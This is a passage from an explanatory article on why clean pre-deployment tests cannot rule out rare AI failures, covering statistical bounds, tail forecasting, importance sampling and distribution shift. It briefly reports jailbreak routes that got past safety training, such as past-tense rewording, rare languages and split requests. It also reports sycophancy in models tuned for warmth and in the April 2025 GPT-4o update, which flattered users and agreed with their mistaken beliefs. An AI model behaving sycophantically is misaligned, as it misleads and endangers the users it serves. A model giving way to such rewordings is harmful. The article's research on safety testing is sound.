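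The test cases must also be a random sample of the uses the system will have in production. A chatbot that fails in every Spanish conversation could still pass a test written only in English. A company with 20% Spanish-speaking customers would then have a failure rate of at least 20%. A clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless separate evidence connects them. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary users' queries, so this is a practical concern.

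The bound also assumes that the judge, human or machine, detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects one particular kind of failure, the test puts no bound on that kind.

The rule assumes that the developers planned the test in advance and ran it once. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developers keep issuing patches that don't help and run 3,000 fresh tests after each one, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first fourteen runs will have no failures. They may then sincerely believe that the last patch worked. Reusing the same 3,000 conversations is worse, because the developers can then fix those particular conversations and little else.

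Most developers find failures and fix them as they go. They then want to know how likely the next use is to fail in a way they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953, which divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If 3,000 conversations reveal twelve kinds of failure and six appeared only once, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 0.2%.

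*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developers check it and whenever they decide to stop testing. The basic method requires inputs sampled from real use, but the paper extends it to cases where the test mix differs from production in a known way. The bound covers only new kinds of failure, so it doesn't include known kinds that continue because a fix didn't work.

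### How many clean tests would "zero incidents" take?

A bound of 0.1% still allows one failure per 1,000 uses on average. To promise zero failures over N uses, a vendor would want at least a 95% chance that all N go well. If p is the failure rate, (1 − p)ᴺ has to be at least 0.95, so p has to be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes about 58N tests with no failures (3 divided by 0.051/N).

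For the chatbot with a million conversations a month, the vendor would need 58 million clean test conversations, almost five years' worth, to support a promise about one month. Running them may be affordable, but judging them is harder, since people would need about 490 working years to read them all at one minute each.

Not every failure harms somebody, so a promise about incidents is somewhat easier to support. If one failure in a hundred leads to harm, the requirement drops to about 580,000 tests without a failure. But the vendor then needs good evidence for that rate, which is hard to get in a laboratory because no customer acts on the answers.

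Bayesian statistics gives a smaller number. In this approach the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what she believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of N further clean uses after n clean tests is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᴺ over all rates, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. The first average is 1/(n + N + 1) and the second is 1/(n + 1), so the answer is

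(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a million conversations without a failure is 3,001/1,003,001, or about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the vendor needs roughly 19 times as many clean tests as conversations, which is 19 million here instead of 58 million.

The two methods nearly agree about the failure rate itself, since an analyst who starts with a uniform prior is also 95% sure after the test that the rate is below about 3/n. But the 58N calculation assumes the worst rate within that bound and still requires a 95% chance of success, so it includes two safety margins. The Bayesian calculation averages over all the rates, and the average is about 1/n, a third of the bound, which is why 58 is about three times 19.

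The right number depends on what the buyer wants. The larger one covers the case where the system is about as bad as the test allows. The smaller one is a reasonable basis for a bet if she accepts the uniform prior, which is a strange one. It assumes a 50% chance, before any testing, that the system fails more than half the time, and that is too pessimistic for most products on sale. A vendor could fairly propose a more favourable prior, but would have to justify it. With either method, a test of a few thousand cases comes nowhere near supporting a promise of zero failures.

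### How far should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at some rate or at half that rate. A test with no failures is somewhat more probable at the lower rate. Dividing its probability at the lower rate by its probability at the higher rate gives the factor by which a clean result should reduce the odds that the model has the higher rate.

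AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table gives Kaur's results for a test of that size, with the evidence converted from bits into factors.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts clean | Factor by which a clean result lowers its odds | Prompts needed for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
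| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Suppose someone initially thinks the two models are equally likely. After a test with no failures, she should give the worse model about a 7% chance if its harm rate is 1%. If its harm rate is 0.1%, she should still give it about a 44% chance, so she has learned very little from the test. Comparing the worse model with a much better one reduces the number of prompts needed by only half, even if the better model never fails.

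How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs evidence that cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of a hundred. That takes 915 prompts without a failure at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. Kaur assumes that no benchmark will have more than 100,000 independent prompts. If so, once the harm rate falls below about one in 72,000, even a full benchmark with no failures cannot cut the odds in half. Kaur concludes that developers should then stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

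Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison can mislead. If the worse model has a harm rate of 1%, it should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the better model, though weaker evidence than a clean run. For rates below about 0.13%, the single failure is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the harm, while no clean run can prove that it is incapable.

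A more skilful test can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds of "unsafe" by a factor of nine. If it would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the factor is only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples. To measure a real campaign's success rate against unsafe models, testers have to run it against a model that they know has the dangerous capability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result. A campaign also tests only whether a determined attacker can get the harmful output, so it doesn't yield a failure rate for ordinary use.

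Kaur compared these requirements with eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. A test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. For a model with a 0.1% harm rate, it needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

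The suites are worse at comparing two models, which is what many safety announcements do. If the old model has a harm rate of 1% and the new one 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest suite gives a 59% chance, and AdvBench gives 23%.

Kaur's audit took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, mainly checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. These details affect the exact percentages, but not the conclusion that a few hundred prompts can rule out only common failures, not rare ones.

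In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability. They found that several widely cited ones were statistically underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support that conclusion at the threshold their policy claims implied. Finding no sign of a capability in such an evaluation does not prove that the capability is absent.

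Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since each additional test adds another chance of a false all-clear. If a vendor wants 95% confidence in twenty clean results together, the simplest correction roughly doubles the bound on each failure rate, from 3/n to 6/n. They also offer a procedure that checks results as they arrive and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A clean run must still meet the rule of three, however, because any procedure that approves a system after fewer than 3/p clean trials will approve one with failure rate p more than 5% of the time.

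### What aviation and self-driving cars ran into

Engineers faced this problem earlier with life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for about ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

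Butler and Finelli also checked whether debugging offers a shortcut. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Extrapolating that trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

An AI vendor can test faster, because it can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and doesn't have to wait for customers to type. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day in normal use, but which testers can run at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. But they noted that somebody also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. That is probably the case for a chatbot that writes paragraphs of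 advice.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no knowledge about a program and sees it run for some period without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same period again before its first failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion clean hours first, or about 114,000 years. The formula for the chatbot gives nearly the same result, with an even chance of about 3,000 more clean conversations after the first 3,000.

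Testing also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system in which the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Programmers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain seldom appear. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

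According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far these cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse. This is the rule of three again, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that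 distance. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Paddock said in a RAND statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), that even ten million would not be enough for statistical conclusions.

Common harms are also easier to test for in driving. Fortune's casualty figures work out to about 76 injuries per 100 million miles, so the corresponding test is just under four million miles without an injury. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would fail that test 95% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, it would have to be many times safer than the test is meant to show.

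### Adding evidence from outside the test

Nobody certifies an aircraft from a failure-free test alone, and it would be odd to ignore what else engineers know about a system. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that other evidence should count, but they found that it would have to be extremely strong. In their example, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing must more or less believe that figure before the test begins.

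*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a more careful way of adding such evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers seldom know that much, so they pick a convenient curve, and when the test contains few or no failures, the answer can depend largely on the shape of that curve. Conservative Bayesian inference instead starts from a limited statement that an engineer could defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

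Take the claim of at most one failure in 100,000, and suppose the developers have good grounds, before the test, for 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it lies just above one in 100,000, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. A clean run then changes the odds by the likelihood ratio between those two rates. To move from 90% to 95% confidence in the claim, the developers need about 83,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. If their prior confidence is only 50%, they need about 327,000, so the prior evidence has saved them nothing. (Confidence here means a degree of belief, which is not what it means in the rule of three, so the comparison is rough.)

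The reduction in testing depends entirely on the 90% figure. The outside evidence has to support a stated probability that this system, in the conditions where people will use it, fails no more often than a stated rate. A certificate that the developer follows good practice doesn't establish that probability. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and being cautious about the quality of those data. For a self-driving car, much of the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle, because engineers may be able to build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional means.

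Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a new product will meet its target. If all n earlier products from the same development process met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a 90% chance requires eight successes out of eight. But somebody must have shown that each of those eight products had a failure rate below one in a million, which takes about three million uses without a failure and someone able to notice failures. The eight products must also closely resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. They were writing about conventional software, but a new generation of language model is probably no easier to compare with its predecessors.

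Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Their method also handles tests with a few failures, which suits AI systems better than requiring zero failures. They use a separate calculation for a system that has been significantly updated or moved to a new environment. The assessor has to state what she knows about how the old and new failure rates are related, so a vendor that retrains its chatbot every month would have to do this after each retraining.

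## Can rare failures be forecast or found with fewer tests?

The rule of three counts each conversation only as a pass or a failure, so a chatbot that nearly failed fifty times gets the same bound as one that never came close. Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure, or by choosing inputs that are more likely to cause one. Both approaches can work, but testers need to know something about the inputs the system will receive in production.

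### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An LLM picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the bad output. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies and counting the bad ones. If she can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, she can instead compute the chance of one specific harmful sentence. This takes far less computation and gives a number even for a query that has never produced a bad reply.

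Much of the risk in production often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will go. They first convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then use extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records. Of the three patterns the theory allows for the highest values in a large sample, they assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in production.

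Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the line passes through a probability of 0.0001 for the tenth-riskiest query and 0.01 for the riskiest. Roughly one query in 100 will reach the first level, and one in 1,000 will reach the second. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the line by 0.69 on the score scale, which means taking the square root of the probability. The forecast is therefore 0.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 0.32 for the riskiest of 100,000. Although no query in the test had more than a 1% chance of producing the bad output, the developer should expect 100,000 production queries to include one that produces it about a third of the time.

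To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

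These forecasts are useful, but some miss by a lot. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method did better in a smaller, more realistic experiment, where the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

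A deployment can still be unsafe when the forecast risk for its riskiest query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and with 1,000 test queries their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method assumes that test and production queries come from the same distribution, which was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from one pool. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries. They used Claude models from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

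### When the test misses a kind of input

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, forecasting from 44 prompts at a time. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some production sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

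This is a harsh test of the method, because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors of 5 to 246 are only for each model's worst production size. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran larger tests of a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model. In those tests, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. For two other scores, reply length and overall toxicity, it was too high with all three test sizes. So the method's forecasts can be too high as well as dangerously low, and a developer would have trouble knowing beforehand which to expect.

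Forecasts can be too low because the true scores may bend upwards where the method assumes a straight line, which a better curve might fix. They can also be too low because production contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, and changing the curve can't solve that problem. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a chat model that would probably comply with a request it should refuse, but only on about one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

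Two models that behave identically, except that one has this weakness, will almost certainly produce the same test results. A forecast based on those results will therefore be the same for both models and wrong for at least one. Better statistical methods won't help, because the results don't show which model has the weakness. A forecaster could always predict the worst, but that wouldn't help anyone choose between the two models.

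Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small "test" set and a large "production" set, use the test set to forecast results on the production set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main method, they block adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

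Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The method cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to reduce leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little under half. An earlier attempt on those prompts broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, and the researchers do not count its results as evidence.

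The training inputs in the password game included the rare attacks, and the new passwords faced attacks of the same kinds. The method can therefore make a model's behaviour on known rare inputs easier to forecast, but it does not help find kinds of attack that were missing from the training set.

### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers who know where a system tends to fail can spend most of their tests there, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the uneven sampling. This technique is called importance sampling. For example, if 1% of a chatbot's production conversations concern refunds in a foreign currency, and it gets 2% of those wrong but otherwise almost never fails, its overall failure rate is about 0.02%. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has an 82% chance of showing no failures.

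Suppose the testers instead choose 500 foreign refunds and 500 other conversations, and see ten failures, all of them in refunds. The raw failure rate of 1% is far too high, because foreign refunds make up half of the test but only 1% of production. To correct for this, the testers give each failure a weight, which is the input's share of production divided by its share of the test:

0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

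If 1,000 tests produce ten failures and each failure has a weight of 0.02, they count as 0.2 failures, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.02%. Random testing would have taken about 50,000 conversations to find ten failures.

That figure is an estimate, and an upper bound is harder to get. None of the 500 other conversations failed, but by the rule of three this shows only that their failure rate is at most 0.6%. Unless the testers have another way to rule out failures in such conversations, the bound for the whole chatbot is slightly above 0.6%, or thirty times the estimate. A thousand random conversations without a failure would have given a bound of 0.3%. Importance sampling measures a known weakness efficiently, but it leaves fewer tests for the other conversations, where there may be unknown weaknesses.

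Testers often have to find the weakness first. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a Norwegian company best known for certifying ships, describes a way to do this for drones, vehicles and other physical systems. A statistical model uses early tests to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then selects further tests near it. The testers then mix cases from the failure-prone region with cases from normal operation, weight the failures to correct for oversampling that region, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The normal cases limit how much any one failure can distort the estimate if the testers have misjudged the region. If a share α of the tests comes from the suspected region, no failure can have a weight above 1/(1 − α).

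Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tried this workflow in two simulations. For a car with adaptive cruise control, the upper bound approached the true failure rate much faster than with random testing. For a drone, the gain was small. A million simulated flights gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing, when the true rate was about 1.37%. Their model of the failure region had missed some failures, so they took only 15% of the tests from that region. Failure rates near 1% are easy to measure without special methods, so neither simulation shows how well the workflow performs at a rate of one in 100,000.

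*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied much lower failure rates in LLMs. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring such a rate to within about 10% takes around ten million random tests, whereas 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to put an upper bound on it. The researchers varied the names and numbers in nine school maths problems to get about 100,000 versions of each, then tested three fairly small models on them.

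The failures were heavily concentrated in versions of a problem with particular values. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. On another, Qwen2.5-Math made 86% of its errors when the recipe called for one part water, because it unnecessarily converted cups into teaspoons. Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a problem, note which names and numbers appear in the failures, and pick those more often in the next round. They do this ten times and then weight the results.

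Targeted testing needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing in the best case, but most reductions were less than fivefold. The best result also depended on having the model answer each question sixteen times and counting only the majority answer. With four attempts per question, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. Majority voting removes random slips and leaves the consistent errors, which are easier to target. Chatbot users normally get a single reply, which can still contain random slips.

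Even so, the method can separate models that look equally good on a benchmark. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed at a rate of 254 per million and Qwen2.5-Math at 614 per million. On an ordinary test of 1,000 questions, either model would probably make one error or none.

Kim and colleagues could calculate the weights because they had defined the set of problems and knew how likely each version was. Nobody has a similar list of possible customer conversations and their probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead fixes a reference distribution of prompts and estimates how often twelve models use extreme amounts of computing resources on it. Unlike a red team's search for failures, this method gives a probability, but it applies only to the reference prompts.

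Importance sampling also works on the replies to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from an unsafe model and reweight them to match how likely the model under test is to write them. With 500 samples, they can estimate a harmful-output probability of about one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 replies would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply. The method could allow elicitation probabilities to be measured with far fewer samples. However, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

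### Stopping a test when the results look good

Tests cost money, so testers often watch the results come in and stop once they are good enough. Stopping this way invalidates ordinary confidence bounds. Suppose a tester wants to show that a failure rate is below 1%. She can plan 299 tests and allow no failures, plan 473 and allow one, or plan 628 and allow two. If she commits to one of these plans in advance, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing.

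But suppose the tester starts with the first plan, then extends it to 473 tests after one failure and to 628 after a second. The same system now has a 7.6% chance of passing by the second attempt and 9.3% by the third. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test in this way is certain to get a false result eventually.

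Anytime-valid methods solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, her money cannot grow on average, however she bets. In that case, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If she reaches $20, she can stop and reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how often she has looked at the results.

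For example, she might bet as if the true failure rate were 0.2%. Each clean test then multiplies her money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each failure leaves her with a fifth of it. She reaches $20 after 373 clean tests, or after 574 tests with one failure. That is 20 to 25% more testing than the fixed plans require, which is reasonable given that she can stop at any time.

A tester who wants a bound on the failure rate rather than a yes-or-no answer can bet against every possible rate at once and keep the rates her bets have not yet ruled out. The resulting range, called a confidence sequence, holds at every point in the test simultaneously. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses one to audit mislabelled data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) discusses the same kind of bet for systems already in use, which continually produce new predictions.

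Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose which cases to examine as she goes. An auditor who hunts for weak spots cannot estimate the average failure rate, because her cases are not a random sample. She can instead test the claim that the system performs well enough on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. She bets against whichever subgroup looks weakest, and if her money reaches $20, she can reject the claim. A second series of bets, which can begin only after she has used up a preset search budget, tests the hypothesis that her search will find a weak subgroup. If she can reject that hypothesis, the system passes the audit.

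In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could prove the problem with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited an LLM-based tool that extracts facts such as housing and substance use from patients' clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. When the required agreement was 83%, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

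Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak subgroup, because they rarely looked in the right place. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would show that the system is sound if the auditor were certain to find any weak subgroup given enough time, but it is hard to know whether a real auditor meets that condition. Passing an audit designed to find a defect as large as a subgroup with 5% of the inputs and accuracy below 83% also gives little evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

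### What the numbers still depend on

With these methods, a vendor can forecast failures over a stated number of uses, or estimate a failure rate with an upper bound that remains valid if the testers stopped early, rather than report only that it found no failures. DNV describes such a bound as conditional. It depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real system, the assumed operating conditions are right, and the statistical requirements hold. For a chatbot, it also depends on whether the judge recognises a bad reply, and more tests of the same kind cannot establish that any of these conditions are met.

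The assumed mix of inputs can greatly affect the estimate. If foreign refunds make up 5% of production conversations instead of 1%, the refund chatbot's failure rate is 0.1%, five times the estimate. The vendor can easily correct this error once it has production logs, because the testers measured the failure rate for these refunds separately. The correction is much harder if production includes kinds of conversations that the testers never tried.

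Schwarzer and Niekum show how a developer can adjust her forecast if risky inputs are more common in production than in the test. If inputs above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common, she can run the forecast for ten times the expected number of uses. She still needs evidence for the factor of ten. A close overall match between test and production inputs does not provide it, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can have nearly identical risk scores by standard statistical measures, yet differ by any amount in their riskiest cases.

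## Why can a system that passed its tests fail in production?

Every bound and forecast so far applies to the system the testers ran, on inputs like the ones they gave it. After release, customers send other inputs, some hostile, and the vendor keeps changing the product. Users also check a tool less as they come to trust it. Sometimes the test itself was faulty, so passing it meant very little.

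### Inputs missing from the test

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in a test and those in production. Workado's customers created an obvious shift when they submitted marketing copy to a detector built for academic text. Usually the shift is harder to spot and has to be measured.

Kaur did this for AdvBench and for HarmBench, a similar benchmark with 400 prompts. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries, picked at random from the opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity was measured by shared words and, separately, by meaning as a neural network represents it. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. By another measure, the two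 benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so passing both is still weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

This is partly to be expected, since few people start a conversation by asking how to build a bomb. Kaur cautions that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, while production traffic also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from the ordinary queries and close to the attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. The similarity scores also don't measure failure rates, since a model may handle two very different prompts equally well.

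The more basic problem, as with the chatbot that failed only in Spanish, is that a clean test result on one distribution of inputs sets no upper bound on the failure rate on another without an assumption that links the two. This problem doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. Suppose the inputs that cause failures make up one in a million of those the testers draw from, but 90% of those in production. A test of 3,000 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the chatbot will then fail nine times out of ten in production.

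Test results can bound the failure rate in production if we assume that no kind of input is more than k times as common there as in the test, much like the assumption Schwarzer and Niekum use to adjust forecasts. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3k/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of clean tests. With 3,000 clean tests and a k of 10, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. However large k is, the assumption fails if production includes a kind of input that the testers could never have drawn.

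The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites a medical study of models that had strong benchmark scores. Some of their answers across more than 300,000 real interactions were still clinically unsafe or ambiguous. The report concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use.

### Users who look for weaknesses

An ordinary failure rate is an average over the inputs people happen to send, but an attacker can keep trying inputs until one causes a failure, and then use it again.

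Suppose one hostile phrasing in 100,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A test of 1,000 random phrasings has a 99% chance of missing all of them. But if 1,000 users each try 100 phrasings, there is a 63% chance that at least one user succeeds. Once that user posts the phrasing online, others can copy it, and the share of hostile requests that succeed may rise from one in 100,000 to one in ten, even though the vendor has not changed the chatbot.

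Finding a way around a model's safeguards need not take much skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which simple rewording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, got around a model's safety training. Safeguards can also fail when a request is in a language that was rare in the training data. According to the report, such attacks have become harder, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

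Kaur explains this by distinguishing a model that has learned to refuse certain phrasings from one that avoids the harm however the user asks. If both refuse every prompt on a fixed list, testers can't use that list to tell them apart. Kaur therefore recommends that testers hold back whole families of attacks and report how much more often the model gives in to these than to familiar ones. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one is evidence only about the families the testers thought of.

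Red-teamers adapt their attacks, so a red-team exercise comes closer to real misuse than a fixed list of tests does. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the result depends heavily on who takes part, their instructions, the number of rounds and which tools the model can use. The public also has far more time than any red team, since people can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale.

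### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. After the test, the vendor may retrain the model, edit its fixed instructions, add documents to its database or give it a new tool. Each change can look too small to justify repeating a forty-day assessment.

Benchmarks can miss errors that come from changing a model's tone. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors. They promoted conspiracy theories, agreed with users' mistaken beliefs and gave unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A vendor who made this change to please customers and then reran the benchmarks might have found nothing wrong.

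### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT, although OpenAI hadn't set out to make the model warmer. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's fairly frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), makes this one of the few cases where outsiders can see what a vendor's internal checks looked like.

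OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also spent time talking to it. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. The safety evaluations, which can block a launch, concentrated on harm by malicious users, with further tests of answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

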